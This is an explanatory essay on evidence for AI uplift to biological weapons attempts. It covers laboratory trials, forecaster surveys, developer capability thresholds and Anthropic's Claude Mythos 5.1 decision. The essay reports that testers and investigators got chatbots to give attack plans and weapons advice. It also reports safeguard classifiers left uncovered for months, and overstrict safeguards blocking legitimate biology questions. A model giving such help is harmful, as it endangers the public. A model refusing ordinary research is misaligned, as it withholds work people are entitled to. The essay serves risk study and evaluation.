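The American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos ran a much smaller study, published in 2025. Its ten participants were employees with no wet-lab experience. Some could use an AI reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. They had to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a small protein, whose presence had to be confirmed with an instrument.

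The researchers saw some signs that AI helped, but ten people are far too few to establish that it did. For example, four of five people with AI might succeed, compared with one of five without it. If AI made no difference and five of the ten were going to succeed anyway, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still occur by chance about 10% of the time.

In the pilot, a model's instructions included pressing a red button on a device that had no red button. A biologist would have looked for another control, but the beginners could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or they had the wrong machine. Switching to a stronger model that searched for information before answering reduced such problems.

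Most written tests would miss an error like this, because a grader who reads "press the red button" has no reason to object unless the machine is in front of him. An expert would get past the mistake in a few seconds, but it can stop a novice completely. Newer models might avoid it by asking for a photograph of the device.

### A model that improved a working protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment without novices in which GPT-5 improved a harmless cloning protocol by a factor of 79. OpenAI worked on the experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up.

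For the main part of the protocol, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them and gave the results to the model, which used the data to propose the next round. Nobody guided it beyond answering clarifying questions. GPT-5 also proposed 13 variations of a second part in a single round. Together, the best versions of the two parts produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard protocol from the same amount of starting DNA.

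The first tests measured each variation only once, so an ordinary one could rank at the top by luck. When the scientists repeated the tests on the eight best variations of the main part, many showed smaller effects. The final figure is much more reliable because it comes from repeated measurements.

The factor of 79 measures the increase in a working protocol's yield, not the increase in a person's chance of success. The standard protocol already worked for these scientists, so the higher yield hardly changed their chance of succeeding. It would help a novice succeed only if low yield was the reason for failure.

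The experiment had no control group either. OpenAI compared GPT-5's protocol with the standard one, not with what the scientists might have found by trying a similar number of their own ideas. The conditions also suited a model unusually well, because results came back within a day or two, success was easy to count, and trained people did exactly what the model proposed. OpenAI notes that the gains are specific to its set-up.

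The work shows that a model can learn from real experimental results and find a useful change that is not in the standard instructions. That is closer to what an experienced researcher does than answering a question about a described failure. It is evidence against the claim that LLMs can only repeat published protocols, and it is more relevant to how much they could help skilled people than to how much they could help beginners.

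The team also built a robot that could carry out a written protocol, and had it run the standard version and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improvement was 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement when people did the work. But with either version, the robot produced only about a tenth as many successful colonies of bacteria as people following the same instructions, so something the instructions did not state made the difference. OpenAI suggests that the robot was less precise with liquids and temperatures and lacked some of the subtleties of human handling.

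### What a supplied laboratory makes easier

The robot, the Los Alamos employees and Active Site's students all worked in laboratories that somebody else had built and stocked. Hong and colleagues deliberately left buying materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial. Several other conditions of the trial differed from those a person working alone would face, and not all of them made the work easier.

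| Condition in the trial | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Equipment and materials were in the building | Easier |
| Participants could have their DNA checked, with results within a day | Easier |
| Staff supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so an earlier failure did not spoil it | Easier |
| The work was legal and nobody had to hide it | Easier |
| Participants had 156 hours in total | Harder than for someone with a year to spare |
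| They could not study at home or ask anyone for help | Usually harder |
| The tasks and pass marks were fixed | Harder than for someone free to choose another route |

Both groups had access to the checks, which may have been the most valuable help because a participant whose DNA was wrong could find out the next day and start again. Someone without the checks might carry a faulty product through every later step.

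Separating the tasks also kept errors in one from affecting the others. In a real project, each stage uses what the previous one produced, so a small defect can ruin the next stage. The researchers kept the tasks separate on purpose, partly for safety, so that participants who completed all five would not have learned to make anything dangerous. "Completing the core sequence" therefore meant succeeding at three separate exercises, not carrying one product from beginning to end.

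Active Site says the stand-in virus is also generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Producing a small amount of a virus is well short of completing a weapons project. The trial did not include making larger quantities, keeping the product stable or spreading it, the later stages that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most assessments neglect.

A person who fails a stand-in task under these conditions would very probably have failed at the real procedure in the same eight weeks, but someone who succeeds might still fail at the real procedure. The trial's completion rates are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how many such novices could complete a dangerous procedure in that time. They are weaker evidence about people who have more time or find an easier route.

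A trial in a supplied laboratory can understate the ratio by which an LLM raises the chance of success, yet overstate the difference in percentage points. Suppose, as an invented example, that beginners want to bake and sell wedding cakes. In a borrowed professional kitchen, 6% succeed without an LLM and 9% with one, a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 3 percentage points. Only one in ten could equip a kitchen of their own. If the LLM helps only with baking, it raises beginners' overall chance of success from 0.6% to 0.9%, so the ratio is still 1.5 but the difference is only 0.3 points. If the LLM also doubles their chance of equipping a kitchen, their overall chance rises to 1.8%, which makes the ratio 3 and the difference 1.2 points.

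Secrecy is the hardest condition to imitate. Someone working in secret can't ask colleagues why an experiment failed, may have to buy supplies without attracting attention, and will probably have worse facilities. An LLM might be more useful to such a person because it partly replaces the colleagues, or less useful because it can't supply the equipment needed to follow its advice. Hong and colleagues forbade outside help, so their trial reproduces the isolation but not the fear of discovery or the poor facilities.

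Future trials could include some of the missing steps without becoming dangerous. Participants could equip an empty room on a budget, order ordinary supplies themselves, and use the product of each harmless task in the next. But each added step would make success rarer, and too few participants in the existing trial completed the tasks to measure uplift precisely. A more realistic trial would need many more people, or longer deadlines, to measure the same uplift.

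## Chat transcripts and reports of real misuse

Volunteers in laboratory trials don't intend harm, and researchers choose their tasks. Chat transcripts and police records show what models have told people outside trials, and what people with worse motives have asked. These records are poor evidence of uplift because they have no control group and usually end with the model's answer, before anyone has tried to act on it.

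### Transcripts from scientists who test models

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes more than a dozen conversations that scientists who test chatbots shared with the newspaper in the months before April. The chatbots' answers covered how to obtain biological materials, turn them into weapons and use them.

One of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested an unreleased model for a company he would not name. Its plan for an attack shook him, and he went for a walk to clear his head. He said the model "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This is more worrying than the accuracy of any single answer, because it spares the user some of the work of finding the right questions, which the Nth Country physicists had to do themselves. But Relman was describing the model's skill at planning, and a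 model that plans well may still not anticipate a beginner's mistakes at the bench.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because their main problem may be turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. Active Site's trial left out those later stages, so the transcripts are some of the little public evidence of what information models can give about them. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all, and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. Like Kuhn, he worried more about experienced people.

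Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She is right about that difference, as the laser builders found. But the replies do not show how close these chats came to being usable, and the companies have an obvious interest in giving a reassuring answer.

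Google also said its biologists had found the information in its chats to be public and harmless. Public information can still provide uplift to people who would not otherwise have found or understood it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs helped novices even though the control group could use the whole internet.

Testers presumably shared their most alarming conversations, and nobody has reported how many others were useless. A dozen dangerous answers would be much more worrying in fifty attempts than in five thousand.

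### How an expert reader fills the gaps

Suppose a model's recipe for a sponge cake tells the reader to whisk eggs and sugar until thick, fold in the flour, and bake until done. A pastry chef would probably say the recipe works. When she reads "thick", she pictures the trail a whisk leaves in the mixture, and she knows how gently to fold and when to stop. If the recipe names a tin that is too small, she uses a bigger one. The cake rises because she filled in missing details and corrected mistakes, and she may not remember doing so.

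A scientist in the American Midwest asked a Google model for a protocol for making a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words. He told The New York Times that the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm. Both may be true, but how much it would help depends on the person's expertise. A virologist might easily correct the errors, while a beginner may not notice them and may follow one that ruins the whole procedure, as many of Active Site's participants did when models recommended the wrong materials.

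Experts also put some of their knowledge into the conversation. Someone who asks about the right step in the right terms and notices evasive answers will get a better transcript than a beginner would. A 2023 demonstration by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied several of the transcripts, has the same limitation. ChatGPT told him accurately how to assemble a pathogen and what to buy. He put the unassembled materials in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. This showed that a professional could obtain the materials with a chatbot's help, but not that he needed the help. He also rightly stopped before assembling the pathogen, so the demonstration did not test whether the instructions worked.

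Other testers have pretended to be ordinary people. In March 2026, GMA News reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, and CNN had posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped with planning violence in more than half of their responses. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes how federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. So people do not need to be experts, or sound like them, to get an answer. These tests only produce text, though, and someone with more than a beginner's knowledge has to judge whether it would be useful.

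Experts can underestimate as well as overestimate what a beginner could do. Growing human cells, for example, proved easier for Active Site's novices than experts had expected. An expert who remembers years of training may also dismiss a text that would save a beginner several weeks. To guard against both errors, evaluators can have experts write down everything they had to supply or correct, and mix the transcripts with material from an ordinary search without telling the experts which is which. In planning trials, blind grading with a control group serves much the same purpose.

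### What users asked ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) says the requests date from the summer of 2025 and seem to have come from real users, not testers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they came over the whole period since that summer, which would make them several times less frequent. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons.

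Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and found some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees said that even high-school biology students could follow some of the step-by-step guides. These judgements concern accuracy and whether a reader could follow the text. Neither group could observe whether the instructions worked, and no high-school student tried them. It is also unclear what share of the answers fit these descriptions, or whether the worst ones concerned poisons or pathogens, which can differ greatly in difficulty.

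OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and American law did not require it to. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that the company contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI also says it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful information.

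A banned account shows that someone was interested in poisons, but they may have been writing a thriller, worrying about a child who had eaten a berry, or testing what the chatbot would say. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have been tests. In an invented example, 500 users are banned and one in fifty meant to hurt someone. If ChatGPT had raised those ten people's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the expected number of additional successes would be 0.2. With the same 500 bans but only one user who meant harm, it would be 0.02.

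The count also leaves out anyone OpenAI did not detect, and a careful person might avoid asking openly. But Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and lawyer, says in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) that suspects often ask very direct questions because they believe their chats will stay private.

A ban may have stopped some of these people, but OpenAI could no longer see what they did afterwards. They could have lost interest, turned to another chatbot or bought a book. Since the police did not hear about them, nobody seems to have checked whether any of them had equipment, materials or training, which would have been much better evidence of their ability than the chats were.

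### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In a few cases, investigators have connected a chat to an attack. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to an affidavit summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he had used an AI chat application to research explosives that January.

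The bomber had other help besides the chatbot. Prosecutors accused a second man of sending him large quantities of materials, staying with him for two weeks and "running experiments" with him in a garage. According to the FBI, the bomber had access to a large quantity of commercially available chemicals (Los Angeles Times, 2025). These are allegations in a criminal complaint, not findings by a court. The department's account does not describe the chatbot's answers or connect them to anything the two men later did. The answers might have corrected a mistake that would otherwise have stopped him, or he might have ignored them. With a partner, materials and months for experiments, he could probably have managed without the chatbot, but the public record isn't enough to be sure.

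Florida's attorney general made a stronger claim about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The attorney general said that ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice", and opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The company replied that the chatbot had given information available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence*. A court could hold someone responsible for advice without deciding whether the attack would have failed without it. A shooting also has few hidden prerequisites compared with making a pathogen, so even proof that the advice mattered would be weak evidence that a chatbot could help with a long technical procedure.

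The case closest to biology comes from India, where police in Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to prepare a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that used AI. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, the information was already online. The case suggests that at least one person with serious intent thought a chatbot was worth asking. But he had medical training, and police arrested him before anyone could learn whether his preparations would have worked.

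Pearl mentions a case with a clearer result, in which members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their vehicles, then used the vehicles in a successful attack. They had also practised a great deal, and Pearl says a good book would probably have helped as much. If so, the chatbot's advice was useful but gave them almost no uplift.

More such cases will appear simply because more people use chatbots. If 60% of adults use one regularly, we should expect about 60% of attackers to have used one even if it never helped them, just as nearly all of them have used a search engine. Investigators also search chat logs mainly for evidence of motive and state of mind. A question can be enough to show these, so investigators care much less about whether the answer was any good.

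### What an absence of attacks can show

None of these cases is a completed biological attack. The New York Times counts a few dozen such attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small, and most of the experts it consulted think a major catastrophe remains unlikely. The lack of a major attack since capable chatbots appeared is mildly reassuring, but it has several possible explanations, with different implications for the future.

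| Why no major attack has happened | What could change that |
|---|---|
| Few people want to carry one out | A change in motives, including encouragement from a chatbot |
| The work is too difficult | Better advice, or an attempt by someone more skilled |
| Safeguards or the police stop people | A capable model without safeguards |
| Someone has started but not finished | Time |
| Luck | Nothing has to change |

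Several of these could be true at once. The third may offer less protection later, because Pearl suggests that abilities now limited to models with safeguards could reach uncensored ones in perhaps two years.

A few years without an attack also tell us little about whether AI has raised the risk if attacks were already rare. Suppose serious attacks used to happen once every twenty years on average, and we start out thinking it equally likely that AI has tripled the rate or left it unchanged. The chance of three years without an attack would be 64% if the rate had tripled and 86% if it had not, so seeing three such years lowers the probability that the rate has tripled only from 50% to 43%. It would take 23 years without an attack to make a tripled rate one-tenth as likely as an unchanged one, and by then the models would have been replaced.

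Knowing how many people had tried would help much more, but people who fail have good reason to keep quiet about it. If three people had made serious attempts with an LLM and all had failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If a hundred had tried and all had failed, that upper limit would drop to about 3%.

### Data that would measure uplift

A single case would be most informative if the person had been stuck and the records showed how he got past the problem. Investigators would need dated evidence that he failed at a step, searched elsewhere without finding the reason, received an answer from the model, and then changed what he did and succeeded. Chat logs, purchase records and the suspect's notes might together provide this evidence. Investigators could also check how quickly a similar person would have found the same answer with an ordinary search.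 A log in which the model's advice made things worse would be just as valuable.

To estimate an average effect, researchers would need to include attempts made without AI and attempts that people abandoned. They would also need to count each event once, however many articles cover it. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists reports from several outlets about a single event, the Palm Springs bombing.

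A change in safeguards could provide a rough control group. People who made a certain request just before the change would have received an answer, while those who made it just after would have been refused. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference in how far they later got would be evidence of uplift. Completed attacks would be far too rare to use as the measure, since detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people in each group, all of them seriously trying. Researchers would have to use earlier signs of progress, such as whether someone had obtained materials or completed a first step. The police would also have to follow up both groups.

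American companies mostly decide for themselves what to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. That would make the count of incidents more complete, but measuring uplift would also require finding out what the users could already do and what happened to them afterwards.

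## How forecasters and developers judge uplift

Developers have to decide how to protect a new model long before anyone could collect data like that. Their evidence comes from question tests, graded plans, one large laboratory trial and some alarming chats, and some of it conflicts. Forecasters try to estimate the probability of disaster from this evidence, while developers compare it with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

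### A survey about epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants estimated how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if LLMs reached each of 13 levels of ability. These are some of the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

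| Assumption | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because every epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. The experts also thought safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk in the influenza scenario.

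Oddly, the experts raised their estimate slightly more for a high VCT score than for a world in which half of non-experts can make a live virus. The difference may be noise. But the experts may also have taken a high score as a sign that AI would be very capable in general, in which case the 1.5% reflects more than the harm from better troubleshooting alone.

Most participants expected that AI would not match the best team on VCT until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. If the experts' conditional forecast had held, the median estimate would then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute asked a different group of 77 people after the o3 result, the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the second group had a higher proportion of superforecasters and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still,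 it suggests that people react less to an event than they say they will. The first group may also have put too much weight on a test made up of questions.

### Predictions for the Active Site trial

The second group answered questions about Active Site's laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

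| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, expecting more than four times as many people to succeed without an LLM as actually did. They may have overlooked how much they know, like the weapons scientists who called their work easy until they went through it step by step. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the others could be due to chance.

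The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, but less clearly wrong about how much LLMs help. Their medians imply gains of 8 to 15 percentage points, all above the 6.9 points at the top of the trial's confidence interval. But the same medians also imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3 to 2.3, and the trial could not rule out ratios up to 2.62.

Sixty-five people answered a second survey three months later, after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 40% did.

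Such a small change is reasonable if a lack of laboratory skill is only one of several things that prevent an epidemic. The forecasters seem to have thought so, because they said a fivefold uplift would roughly double their estimate of the risk. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without.

The forecasters' estimates also varied widely around the median. In the first survey about the trial, a quarter of them put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The trial's results didn't show whose estimates to trust, because the 15 people who had predicted those results best started with a median risk estimate of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's.

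After seeing the result and one another's forecasts, the group agreed much more closely. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with LLMs would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The median for 2030 was 11%. The 2026 range is narrow, given that the four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters may have stayed close to the result they had just seen. Many forecasters had also underestimated how quickly models would improve on VCT.

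### How the thresholds are worded

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The definitions below come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the High level for biology and chemistry in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 | OpenAI's High |
|---|---|---|---|
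| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Novices with a basic relevant background |
| Kind of weapon | Known, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | New, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Meaningful assistance |
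| Compared with | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |

None of these definitions includes a success rate. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one reader might call that significant help and another might not, so a trial alone could not settle the question. Developers can set numerical limits for a particular test, as Anthropic did for its planning trials, but someone still has to decide what those limits mean for the threshold.

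The last row uses a fixed baseline instead of the usual one, which is the best other help a person could get today. Someone who already has a capable chatbot from one company may gain almost nothing from another company's, and a fixed baseline stops developers from using this as an excuse. Suppose eight models in a row each raise a beginner's chance of success by one percentage point. Each developer could truthfully say its own model added very little, although together they raised the chance by eight points.

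Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The wording changed from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was below CB-2. Under the old wording, the model might have been above the threshold, depending on how Anthropic read the rest of the definition.

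There is a fair case for the new wording. Even a good library significantly helps a team of biologists, so the old phrase could have covered almost any useful model. The new one identifies the expertise that such a team would lack. But a company that changes a threshold shortly before one of its models approaches it should expect outsiders to be suspicious.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Anthropic first acted on CB-1-type concerns in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had results from its question tests, its planning trial and a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight participants followed fairly basic protocols. In the laboratory trial, participants with Claude did no better than those without.

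Anthropic did not find the laboratory result reassuring, because all the participants had done surprisingly well, even those without Claude. If beginners could already manage the practical work, a lack of tacit knowledge might not stop them from using good advice. The company acknowledged that a trial of eight people was not strong evidence either way. It concluded only that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic training.

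A simple inequality explains why a company might act on so little. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives serious uplift, *H* the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

When *H* is very large, even a small *p* can justify safeguards. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the damage in its main scenario at about $100 billion a year. If a model had a 5% chance of causing that much damage, safeguards that prevented half of it would be worth up to $2.5 billion a year. If the true damage were a hundredth as large, they would be worth only $25 million. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

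That scenario also assumes an uplift of 10 percentage points. The confidence interval in Active Site's trial excluded a gain that large on easier exercises, at least within eight weeks. So *p* was probably small for mid-2025 models, although newer models give better advice.

By 2026 Anthropic had become less tentative. According to *CB Threat Models*, it treated Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1, because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts considerable time. It still rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", because it also counted on its safeguards and expected few people to try.

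### The decision about Claude Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 starts from that position, so the CB-1 safeguards applied regardless of the new test results. The tests were about CB-2, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* discusses them.

Most of the case depended on reports from experts and non-experts who questioned the model at length. Anthropic took these reports to show that the model lacked strategic judgement, could not produce ideas at an expert's level, and could not reliably judge how far to trust its own technical guidance. MCNAIR counts possibly fewer than ten experts in these tests, and only three who assessed help with chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually patient or sceptical tester could change the overall impression.

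One automated test required the model to analyse and design RNA sequences. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and about $50 worth of text at Claude Fable 5.1 prices, and MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times the resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so the score may understate what a well-funded team could get from the model. The reviewers recommend raising the allowance and showing how the score changes.

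Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists, and MCNAIR agrees that this is likely. But Anthropic handled uncertainty differently for the two thresholds. It treated a model as dangerous for known weapons once it could not show that the model wasn't. For novel weapons, it treated the model as below the threshold because tests had not shown the ability, even though Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment.

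Above CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of request, and to work on detecting the most worrying threats. A wrong decision would therefore leave some requests unprotected, but Mythos 5.1 would keep the safeguards it already had.

### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic had given outside organisations an early version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. MCNAIR finds it "highly concerning" that the company disclosed no similar outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, where so much depends on judgement. At a minimum, the reviewers want an outsider to see all the unpublished data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example. Anthropic began publishing these risk reports, which cover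 all its models together, in February 2026.

SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it assesses models. It asks for versions without safeguards and decides its own methods. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. It refuses any funding that depends on the results, but sometimes accepts money to cover its costs and discloses this when it does.

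These rules deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest. A less obvious one is that SecureBio helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the *SecureBio* section of an unofficial summary of that model's card. SecureBio therefore understands the tests unusually well, but it may be less inclined than an outsider to say that they measure the wrong thing. A second reviewer who had no part in developing the tests would help.

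Reviewers with access to unpublished material can still disagree with a company. METR had such access when it reviewed a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that claim. The risk could still be low, since this criticism is of the argument.

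Outsiders could also check whether the safeguards were running. In its second risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so for 11 months the company had not fully carried out a properly made decision to act as a precaution. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from known weapons as a result, though not above "low".

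### Trials that take longer than a release

Luca Righetti, who worked on both the epidemic survey and the Active Site trial, argues in a post for METR that a larger laboratory trial would be better evidence than a few experts' impressions but would rarely be ready in time. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory.

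Righetti thinks question tests cannot support a decision by themselves now that models beat experts on most of them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that automatically marked questions still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, that would not delay any release. Developers would keep using quick tests for each model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the company would tighten the safeguards on models it had already released.

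He points out that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Both conditions may fail for a model whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer planning such a release would need the evidence before releasing the model.

Righetti thinks finding people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he puts the cost of VCT at about $0.4 million and of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. New models also overtake experts on question tests within months, so those tests soon become less useful for ruling out danger. Several companies could share the cost of a trial, or government institutes could run it. He expects trials with teams of experts to be even harder to organise, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult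 to define.

Two trials a year would still be expensive if they were large enough to produce clear results. A trial would need roughly 500 to 650 participants, three or four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is easy. But adding models would not make the estimate more precise, and adding participants would require more bench space and staff.

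He also warns that a trial may understate what a model could do for someone who has learned to use it well. A reassuring result from a trial with beginners could go out of date as users improve, even if the model stays the same.

### Whether to act before there is proof

Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed. Classifiers take months to develop, so a company that waited for a clear result would be unprotected for months after learning it needed them. Using safeguards early also lets a company find and fix cases where they block harmless questions.

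Critics think companies have exaggerated the danger and that this is hurting biologists. In June 2026 an anonymous biologist made this case in Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for regulation. The US government then ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model down. The biologist thinks Anthropic is partly to blame for this, and fears that similar warnings about biology will lead to restrictions on legitimate research.

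*Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (Summarised Essays, 2026) mainly argues that because every technology can do harm as well as good, a company that wants to restrict one should have to show that its balance of harm and good is unusually bad. The biologist who wrote the essay considers Anthropic's published research too poor to show this. The complaint has some merit, because the trials had few participants, the rubrics are secret, and the best hands-on study found no significant uplift.

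Anthropic has already addressed part of this. It describes a biological catastrophe as unlikely but very severe, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is. It also says its classifiers block only a narrow class of information and that trusted users can get exemptions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology questions that triggered Fable 5's safeguards by about 85%, so that people could ask about laboratory results or symptoms more freely.

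Both sides can use that figure. It shows that a company can correct overly strict safeguards without giving them up, and that, by Anthropic's own later judgement, most of the questions those safeguards blocked did not need blocking. Nobody seems to have measured how much research was delayed or abandoned as a result, so *C* in the inequality is nearly as uncertain as *H*.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature in December 2024 and concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk, based partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A sceptic could object that the reversal proves little, because the models in Active Site's trial were released around then or later and still gave novices no clear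 advantage. The review may have been right about the models it covered, but anyone who waited for such reviews before acting would always be judging the previous generation of models.

Righetti wants companies to work out beforehand which trial results would require stronger safeguards. They could also address the biologist's complaint about the burden of proof by saying which results would allow weaker safeguards. Without such a condition, a precaution could last indefinitely, however many trials found no uplift.
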